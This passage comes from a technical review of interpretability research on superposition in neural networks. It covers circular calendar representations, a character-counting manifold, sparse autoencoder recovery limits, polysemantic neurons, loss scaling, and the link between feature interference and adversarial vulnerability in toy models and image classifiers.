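| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
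| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

They then intervened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at the word naming the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation to a point on a circle, with one position for each day or month. They moved that point to the position of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer. They measured how far the model's scores shifted from the original answer to the one that fits the new day.

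In early layers, moving the point had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually had a larger effect than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the replacement left the rest of the activation in place, including any information about the original day. The effects faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position in the prompt.

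In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the circle from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the one fitted to the prompts. It shifted the difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the autoencoder's circle shifted the difference to −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the intervention works only because the researchers fitted a circle to 49 prompts.

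Because the averaging also removed any other route to the answer, the intervention doesn't show that the models normally depend on the plane alone.

GPT-2 small has clean circles, but it answers only 8 of the 49 day prompts correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. A circle in the activations is therefore no evidence that a model can do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 might use its circles for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next, or the circles might have no function of their own.

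### One two-dimensional feature or twelve compressed ones

The month circle could be a single two-dimensional feature, where the angle represents the time of year and later layers compute with that angle. It could also come from twelve one-dimensional features, one for each month, that training has placed close together because their words occur together. Prieto and colleagues call the first kind value-coding, because a direction represents a quantity such as a sine or a coordinate, and the second kind presence-coding, because each feature marks whether something is present.

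Both explanations predict a circle in calendar order and a cluster of similar latents in a sparse autoencoder. Engels and colleagues' two scores can't distinguish between the explanations, because they depend only on the shape of the cloud of points, not on what produced it. The patching results also fit both. If twelve directions lie around a circle, moving the activation to July's position makes July the most strongly active month, so the answer should change accordingly.

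Two further observations fit a continuous angle, but separate day features could also explain them. When Engels and colleagues moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer followed the angle. Separate features with equally long directions around a circle would give the same result, because which feature has the largest dot product with the point also depends only on the angle. Mistral also places "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. A network with separate day features could do this by activating Monday strongly and Tuesday weakly.

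Each explanation is correct for at least one small network. The word autoencoders produced a month circle from co-occurrence alone. For the other explanation, Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113 and another to predict the compass direction between two US cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to compress. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles. The second learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it wasn't trained on with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers removed everything outside the directions that carry these values, over 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% on the compass task and from 100% to 94% on addition. Removing those directions instead reduced accuracy to 22% and 3%, respectively.

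Prieto and colleagues propose testing whether a structure matches the features' co-occurrence. For months in ordinary text, this test can't show whether a circle comes from compression or from a feature that the task requires, because months that are close in the calendar also tend to appear together. To separate calendar order from co-occurrence, researchers could train a small language model on text edited so that month names co-occur in a scrambled order, together with calendar questions that keep the true order. A circle in the scrambled order would point to compression, and one in calendar order would point to a feature that the task requires. Researchers could also widen the layer. A circle due to compression should disappear as the months get room to separate, as it did in the twelve-month experiment, while arithmetic on an angle would still need its plane. Prieto and colleagues leave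 such tests on more complex models to future work.

Both explanations could hold for the same model. Co-occurrence might create the circle early in training, and later layers might then learn to do arithmetic with it. The patching in Mistral and Llama provides evidence about whether the models use the circle, but little evidence about how it arose.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can compute with a curved representation, using a task that has no natural set of separate features. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens (words or pieces of words), not the page layout. It has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the maximum from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits.

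Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions contain 95% of its variance. This curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because a single number gives the position along it, even though it bends through several dimensions. Although the curve is not a straight line, a linear probe after the first layers predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, because the curve advances steadily in one direction as it twists.

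Two interventions support the claim that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Removing it in an early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers also replaced the curve position for 42 with positions for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

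The researchers traced the next step to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that use dot products to select which earlier tokens to draw information from. The line width lies on a curve similar to the one for the count and is stored at the line-break tokens. Before a head acts, vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate the curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the remaining space. Near the end of the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

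Gurnee and colleagues explain why one dimension would not be enough. If count and width each lay along a line, their dot product would grow steadily with both and would not mark the point where they match. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a line would also require very large activations at one end. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would solve both problems but would use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise. On this curve, nearby counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have negative dot products, and counts further apart still have positive ones again. The same pattern appears when 150 vectors that each resemble only their neighbours are compressed into a few dimensions, so it is a form of interference.

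Correlated one-dimensional features explain this curve less well than they explain the circle of months. Two character counts never apply to the same token, so co-occurrence in the data doesn't explain why a model would represent 42 next to 43. That placement is useful, however, if the model has to compare quantities.

The curve may not be the only way to track line length. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix-shaped count representation from layer 5 had little effect on line-breaking errors at widths within the normal range, although errors increased as lines became wider. A model with a second source of information about shorter lines would behave this way.

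### What a dictionary of directions returns for a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the counting curve through ten latents in a dictionary. Each latent responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three latents are usually active at once, and together the ten reproduce the curve with slight kinks. Someone who treated each latent as a separate feature would count ten features where the model represents one quantity, and would read the overlaps between neighbouring latents as interference between features.

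Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold:

- In capture, one small group of latents reconstructs every point, with as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
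- In dilution, several redundant latents cover each stretch, and the groups overlap, so the total is much larger than the number of dimensions.

By this definition, capturing a circle takes two latents, but standard latents are never negative, so two of them can cover only a wedge of the plane. A circle centred on zero therefore needs at least three.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space, and summed points on four of them to make each activation vector. They then trained autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, they split the manifolds across unrelated groups, and with many more, the representation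 became diluted.

The best value is surprisingly low. Each manifold needs between one and four dimensions, about 2.6 on average, so reconstructing four at once should take around ten active latents. A separate analysis of which latents fire together gave its clearest groups with 8 to 16 active latents, closer to that estimate. The test is also easier than true superposition in one respect, because the 48 manifolds could have fitted without overlapping. They need 126 dimensions in total if a line segment counts as one.

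Bhalla and colleagues examined manifolds in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, including those for colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. Moving an activation along several of these manifolds smoothly changed the model's word probabilities. The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the layer and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, starting with those that explained most of it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, as expected from dilution. For years, most autoencoders learned some latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. For days, different latents responded most strongly to different days.

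Finding a latent for each day of the week doesn't show whether the model has seven features or one circle, because an autoencoder can divide a circle into seven pieces. Training can also cause the opposite error, merging correlated features into one latent, and a separate test is needed to tell whether the network itself uses the merged direction as a unit. The manifolds seem to be more stable than the latents. Individual directions matched only weakly across different autoencoders, but each autoencoder's latents together located points along a given manifold in closely similar ways.

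These results also affect how researchers search for curves. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, but latents that capture a subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and latents for neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with grouping latents by when they are active. One version used an Ising model, a statistical model that estimates how strongly the latents in each pair excite or exclude each other after accounting for the activity of all the others. Both the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, while cosine similarity did not. The comparison covered only three latents for each of the three manifolds. Still, it offers one possible reason why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable circles, a result they could not explain.

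## Looking for the predicted effects in trained networks

The features of a trained network are unknown, so researchers need measurable stand-ins to test these predictions. They have used compound words, vocabulary tokens, image classes and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

### Neurons that detect compound words

Under superposition, neurons should be polysemantic, and identifying one feature should take several neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for both effects in the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used compound words as features. "Social security" reaches a model as two tokens but has its own meaning, so an early layer has to recognize the pair. Common word combinations far outnumber the neurons in a layer. These combinations are also well suited to sharing neurons, because only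 one word pair can end at a given token, so two of these features are never active at once.

The researchers trained sparse probes, linear classifiers that can use only a few neurons. For each of 21 two-word compounds, a probe had to distinguish the compound from pairs that contained just one of its words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "factors" after "prime" and also to "Coven" after "International". Its strongest responses are misleading, because in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 came from the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

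The researchers found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" and mostly ignore pairs with only one of the words. Each neuron also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

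A second possible sign of superposition is the combination of large input weights and large negative biases. If 36 features lie evenly around a circle and only one is active at a time, a neuron can pick out one feature only by subtracting almost everything it receives, because neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.985. With an input weight vector of length 100 and a bias of −98.5, the neuron outputs 1.5 for its own feature and 0 for all the others. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination of weights and biases mainly in the first quarter of the layers. It could have another cause, though, because a neuron that should respond only when two words appear together also needs a negative bias, even if no features overlap.

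Finding that a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature isn't enough to show superposition either. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a layer could have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe for living female soccer players would then need all three, although none of them is shared between unrelated features. The compound-word neurons are better evidence because each responds to unrelated phrases. But the test doesn't show how many phrases the layer represents, or whether later layers use the sum of these neurons' activations.

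Some features in the same models seem to have a neuron to themselves, as the toy models predict for important features. For example, one neuron responds to French text. When the researchers set such a neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The researchers can't rule out that these neurons have rare additional meanings, which would be hard to find in billions of tokens.

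### Neurons that mix features by chance

Polysemantic neurons can also form in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, attribute this idea, called incidental polysemanticity, to Lecomte and colleagues (2023). A network starts training with random weights, so one neuron may respond to two unrelated features more strongly than any other neuron does. If training then strengthens both connections, that neuron ends up representing both features while other neurons remain unused.

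If each of n features is represented by one of m neurons chosen at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, although at least 900 neurons have no feature at all. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs, they can even satisfy the definition of superposition, as in the earlier example of h = f₁ − f₂, even though limited width did not cause the sharing. Sharing caused by limited width should stop once there is a neuron for every feature, while sharing caused by chance should decline gradually as the layer gets wider.

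That comparison requires knowing how many features there are, which researchers do not know. In Pythia, the probes for compound words needed similar numbers of neurons in small and large models. This could mean that extra neurons did not reduce the sharing, but larger models may also recognize more phrases. These results therefore do not settle why the neurons are shared. Because there are so many word combinations, limited width is the more natural explanation if the layer represents most of them.

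### Loss and the width of the output layer

Another prediction concerns a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss falls as models get larger, roughly following a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that much of this pattern arises because interference shrinks as layers get wider.

They start from the ReLU toy model with one active feature j, whose value is v. If all feature directions have length 1, interference gives every other output i a squared error of about (wᵢ · wⱼ)²v². To estimate this, note that the squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. If the n feature directions spread evenly through the space, the squared overlap between two of them also averages about 1/m. The n − 1 inactive outputs then have a total error of about

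(n − 1)v²/m.

With the number of features fixed, doubling the width halves the error. When n is far larger than m, no arrangement can do much better, because the average squared overlap between n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), or about 1/m. The ReLU and the bias reduce the error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they do not change how the error depends on m.

A network that stored only the m most frequent features would follow a different curve. Its loss would come from the features it dropped and would depend on how often they occur. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1) when α is greater than 1, and only logarithmically when α is 1.

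Liu and colleagues tested both cases on toy models with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (m). They encouraged superposition by pushing the length of every feature direction towards 1, and discouraged it with weight decay. With strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of m, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. In smaller models, the exponent rose above 1 when α was greater than about 1.5, so the 1/m rule holds only if no small group of features dominates too strongly.

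To compare this with language models, the researchers treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The output layer's weights contain a vector for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation vector. The vocabulary often has over 50,000 tokens, while m is at most a few thousand, so the token vectors must overlap. Token frequencies gave an α close to 1. For that value, strong superposition predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, while storing only the most frequent tokens predicts a loss that falls much more slowly as m grows.

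Liu and colleagues measured the loss of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. They fitted the equation

L = C/mᵃ + L₀,

where L₀ is the loss that would remain at any width, for example because language is partly unpredictable. C and a were the same for all models, but each of the 16 combinations of model family and text had its own L₀. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, another series of language models, the researchers inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

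The first figure is below 1 by more than twice its stated uncertainty, but it is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than to a logarithmic decline. The average squared overlap between token vectors also fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a curve. This match is weak evidence, because random vectors, such as those in an untrained output layer, have the same average overlap.

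The derivation for language models applies only to the output layer. It assumes that the final activation vector already points along the correct token's vector, so it leaves out errors from earlier layers. The measured loss includes those errors, and wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this by dividing the loss into one part that depends on width and another that depends on depth. They expect the two parts to fall at similar rates in the models they tested, but their fit cannot separate them. They also cite a theory in which loss is proportional to 1/m because many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors. This theory applies mainly when a network has more capacity than it needs.

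Tokens are also poor stand-ins for what earlier layers represent. A feature such as "this text is in French" has no row in the output matrix, and the fit doesn't depend on its direction or overlaps. The result makes superposition a plausible cause of error in the output layer, where dimensions are certainly in short supply. To test this directly, researchers could change the overlaps between token vectors while keeping width and depth fixed, and see whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

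### Adversarial examples in toy models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer, even though the correct answer has not changed. Superposition could make such attacks easier. Interference is usually small because few features are active together, but an attacker can choose an unusual combination of small changes that all push the same output in the same direction.

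The toy model's equation shows how much this helps the attacker. If the attacker can change the feature values by a vector of length ε, the largest possible change in output i before the ReLU is

ε √Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² = ε‖wᵢ‖²/√Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. With a direction of length 1, a feature that has a dimension to itself changes by at most ε. A feature with a quarter of a dimension can change by 2ε.

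Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as features became sparser, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features the model stored per dimension. They hesitated to draw conclusions about real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more standard attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. They then tested the reverse effect with adversarial training, in which half the training loss came from attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average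 interference of the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. Each input contains evidence for n classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then gives each class a score. For an attack from class s to class t, the best small change to the input is proportional to

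Vᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where V is the matrix that compresses the input and wₛ and wₜ are the vectors that score the two classes. When class vectors overlap, this formula also calls for changes to the evidence for other classes. A standard attack algorithm, which follows the gradient of the network's loss, found nearly the same changes. Their cosine similarity with the formula was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

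With n = m, the researchers found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. This is because, in this task, a linear network with a dimension for every class can reproduce the total evidence for each class. An attacker can then change the answer only by changing which total is largest, and that change also makes the new answer correct.

The researchers also varied the number of classes and the width separately. The table gives the percentage of inputs the network classified correctly under attack.

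| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving along a row adds classes, which could make the task harder even without overlap. Comparing similar numbers of classes largely avoids this problem. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so compression clearly has a large effect in this network.

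Superposition may also explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another. The formula for the best attack depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together does not change it. Stevinson and colleagues found that only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained separately on independent inputs, which arranged the classes differently. The rate was 98% when correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

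### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues used the classes as stand-ins for features. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and varied the layer's width. As in a language model's output layer, the weights contain a vector for each class, so the overlaps between these vectors are known.

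The researchers tested whether these overlaps predict the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car might also raise the score for ship and lower the score for horse. For every class except the original and the target, they compared the side effect expected from the class vectors with how strongly the altered pixels pushed the network towards that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

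The high correlation partly follows from how the two quantities are calculated. For small changes, the push towards a class equals the dot product of its vector with the shift the attack causes in the narrow layer. The expected side effect is the dot product of the same vector with wₜ − wₛ. In two dimensions, a shift that raises the target's score above the original's must point at least roughly along wₜ − wₛ, so the two quantities tend to agree. The result supports the predicted shape of the attacks more than the claim that overlap makes them possible.

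A more direct test is whether attacks become less successful as the narrow layer gets wider. Stevinson and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 2/255 of its range:

| Width as a share of the number of classes (m/n) | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
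| 1.0 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With n = m, the average absolute cosine similarity between class vectors was only 0.12, yet attacks still succeeded on most images. Of the images the network originally classified correctly, it still classified about 20% correctly after the attack at the narrowest width and 15% at the widest. So attacks did not disappear on real images as they had in the artificial task.

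The researchers use the table to argue against another explanation, that a narrow layer simply makes the network less capable and therefore more fragile. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack barely changed. This result suggests that adversarial vulnerability differs from general fragility, but it also shows that attacks can succeed without overlap between class vectors. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment changed only the last part of the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

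Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers of ResNet18, an image classifier, in versions that others had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They had no way to change superposition in this network, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They estimated superposition from the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders that could activate 8, 16 or 32 latents at a time, reasoning that a layer with more features in superposition would be harder to reconstruct. At each limit, more robust networks had lower error.

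The researchers could not think of another change in the network that would have this effect, but robust networks might also discard fine details of the image that attackers could exploit. Their activations would then vary in fewer dimensions and be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap less. A comparison with principal component analysis would help separate these explanations, because that method also reconstructs activations better when they vary in fewer dimensions but is not designed to find overlapping features.

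Attacked images also activated more latents than normal ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack that takes many small steps raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that attacks push many overlapping features at once. However, the extra latents could also appear because attacked images are unusual and the autoencoders describe them poorly.

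### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues tried to measure superposition without a list of known features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up each latent's activation over many inputs. The share of latent i in the total activation of all latents is qᵢ. They then calculate the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, and define the effective number of features as

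F = e^H.

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F/m, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

The researchers interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This interpretation assumes that each latent is a feature and that its share of the activation reflects how much of the layer's capacity it uses. If a dictionary splits one feature into several latents, as happened with the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, F can rise even if the network hasn't changed.

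In toy models, where researchers can observe superposition directly, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. This supports using the measure to compare similar networks, but a high correlation does not show that the count itself is right, so it does not establish 1 as the exact point where superposition begins. In Pythia-70M, the measure was highest in the early layers that follow attention, which broadly agrees with the weights and biases Gurnee and colleagues examined.

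Adversarial training gave less expected results. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested several types of image classifier on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The effective number of features fell when the task was complex or the network was small, but rose when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. In those cases, robustness and measured superposition increased together.

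This contradicts the simple claim that more superposition always means more vulnerability, but not necessarily the ResNet18 result. Those networks classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, a demanding task for a fairly small network, so Bereska and colleagues would also expect a reduction. The toy models of Gorton and Lewis also had limited capacity, with five features for every dimension.

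### Why two measures of superposition can disagree

The measures could move in opposite directions even on the same network, because they respond to different properties. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features at 120 degrees to one another, and a sparse autoencoder recovers them perfectly. If one feature accounts for 80% of the total activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 1.9 and F/m is 0.95, just below the threshold for superposition. If all three are equally active, F is 3 and F/m is 1.5, although the feature directions and their overlaps are the same.

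Adversarial training could therefore raise the entropy-based count just by making a network use its features more evenly. If it also made fewer features active on each image, a sparse autoencoder with a fixed limit on active latents could reconstruct the layer more accurately. The entropy-based count would then indicate more superposition and the reconstruction accuracy less, even if the angles between features had not changed.

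| Measure | What it uses | A change that can affect it while the angles between features stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | The squared lengths of known feature directions, added up and divided by m | Making all feature directions longer |
| Reconstruction error | How well a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations with a given number of latents | Activating fewer features on each input |
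| Entropy-based count | How evenly activation is spread over the latents | Using features more equally |

The network's task also matters, as the effect of weight decay shows. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, stronger weight decay reduced superposition because the networks stopped storing rare features. Stevinson and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect in CIFAR-10 classifiers without a narrow layer. With more weight decay, 95% of the variance fit in 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the side effects of attacks followed the class overlaps more closely. These networks had to distinguish all ten classes and could not lower their loss by ignoring rare ones, so weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they used rather than the number of features they stored.

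A measure can show a high correlation in toy models and still fail in trained networks. When researchers make a toy model's features rarer, the number of stored features and the overlap between them usually increase together, so a measure that responds to only one of these can look accurate. In a trained network, the two can change separately. A stricter validation would independently vary the number of features, their overlaps and how evenly the network uses them.

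## How sparse autoencoders estimate features, and when they find the wrong ones

Several measurements on trained networks treat the latents of a sparse autoencoder as the network's features. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations with little latent activity, and it can sometimes do this better with wrong directions than with the network's true feature directions.

### The training objective

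Researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activation vector h at one layer. The autoencoder computes a list of latent values a from each h, and then a reconstruction ĥ:

a = σ(U(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Da + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the columns are estimates of the feature directions wᵢ. The entries of a are estimates of the feature values. The matrix U and the biases b and c are also learned. The activation rule σ sets most latents to zero. The step that produces a is called the encoder, even though it reads feature values from an activation vector, which superposition theory calls decoding.

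The dictionary has many more latents than the layer's m dimensions. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most m directions, so they cannot give each feature its own when there are more than m features.

The simplest activation rule is a ReLU, combined with a penalty on the size of the latent values, called an L1 penalty. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ,

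where λ sets the strength of the penalty and each direction in D has length 1. Without the length limit, training could lower the penalty by making the latent values smaller and the directions longer. The penalty also biases the values. If a single latent with the correct direction represents a feature of value f, the loss is (f − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = f − λ/2. Every active feature therefore comes out too small by the same amount.

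Two other rules avoid this bias. TopK keeps the k largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so researchers directly choose L0, the average number of active latents. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and keeps only values above it, without changing them. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active rather than on how large their values are. For example, if three latents have values of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2 before the rule applies, a ReLU keeps the first two, while TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keep only the first.

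In very large dictionaries, many latents stop activating and then stop learning. Shi and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which up to 90% of latents died. With a changed initialization and an extra loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

### Assumptions taken from superposition theory

The formula for ĥ is the additive model with learned directions, so an autoencoder assumes that features combine by addition. It also assumes that each feature has a single direction and one non-negative value, so it represents a curved feature with several latents, as with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The activation rule assumes that few features are active at a time. Because the data come from one layer, a feature that the network builds up over several layers appears only in the form it has at that layer.

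The encoder adds the assumption that each latent's value can be read by taking one weighted sum and applying a simple rule. The sparse recovery methods with the strongest guarantees instead solve an optimization problem for each input. One argument for the simpler encoder, reported by Shi and colleagues, is that a network may be unable to use features that take a long search to read, because its own layers can perform only simple operations. The researchers who made this argument did not test it.

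### Exact reconstruction with the wrong directions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores four features as two opposite pairs, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four latents along these directions can reconstruct any point in the plane, with one pair supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Rotating all four latents by any angle keeps the reconstruction exact, because any two perpendicular axes can describe a plane. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have zero reconstruction error, but only one set of directions matches the features.

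A sparsity penalty can favor the correct dictionary over the rotated one. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the correct dictionary represents it with one latent at 1. The rotated dictionary needs two latents at 0.71 each, which raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied when an autoencoder must recover the true features. Their autoencoder uses the same weights to encode and decode, with no biases and no sparsity penalty. They assume that the features are independent and have the same distribution, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. They prove that the true directions minimize the reconstruction error in the limit where features are so rare that at most one is active at a time. The ReLU then removes all interference, so the reconstruction is exact.

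They also state that, with as many latents as features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The example of two opposite pairs contradicts this claim, because it meets all their conditions and the rotated latents also have zero error. Their proof works through two perpendicular features, then extends the result to every other arrangement without further argument. So extreme sparsity in the data makes the true directions one of the best solutions, but excluding the others requires a sparsity penalty or limit during training.

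Cui and colleagues show that recovery fails in a different way when features are active together. In one example, three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. Latents with exactly the right directions return 0.5, 0.2 and 0. For the last two features, the activation vector contains only the difference between their values, 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so no decoder could tell this case from one in which the values were 0.2 and 0. This error does come from superposition, because the layer had already lost the information.

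The reconstruction error can be small even when the latents misestimate the feature values. In another example from Cui and colleagues, three directions lie at 120 degrees to one another, and the feature values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Latents along the true directions return 0.3, 0 and 0. The squared error in the feature values is 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.50, but the squared error in the reconstructed activation is only 0.03. The three directions add up to zero, so an equal error in all three values doesn't change the activation. In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, they found that each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer, as their theory suggests.

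*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more positive result. The paper assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions with non-negative coefficients, and it allows more directions than dimensions. Its algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep the latent active on a suitable share of inputs, instead of using an L1 penalty or a TopK rule. The paper proves that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the true directions if the data come from its statistical model and meet some further conditions.

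Cui and colleagues describe which dictionaries minimize a loss, but not whether training finds them. Chen and colleagues prove that a particular training procedure finds the true directions, but their proof does not cover the L1 and TopK autoencoders that most studies use. They also applied a more practical version of the procedure to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched the best alternatives on reconstruction at a given sparsity. That result does not confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold for the model, because good reconstruction is possible without the right directions.

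### Latents for combinations

Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports experiments on a case like Apollo Research's colours and shapes, where every input has one feature from each of two sets of two. A ReLU toy model with two dimensions stored the features in each set as opposite directions, the same arrangement as in the example above. Autoencoders trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonals between these directions, so each latent stood for a combination such as "red square".

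The L1 penalty favors combining features that appear together. If both active features have value 1, the true dictionary needs two latents at 1, for a penalty of 2, while the diagonal dictionary needs only one latent at 1.41. Varying the learning rate and the penalty strength over two orders of magnitude did not solve the problem. The pairs may have been the natural units of this data, because no feature ever appeared without a partner. In a further experiment, features therefore appeared alone on 75% of inputs. More autoencoders then found the true features, but many still learned combinations, with no clear dependence on the training settings.

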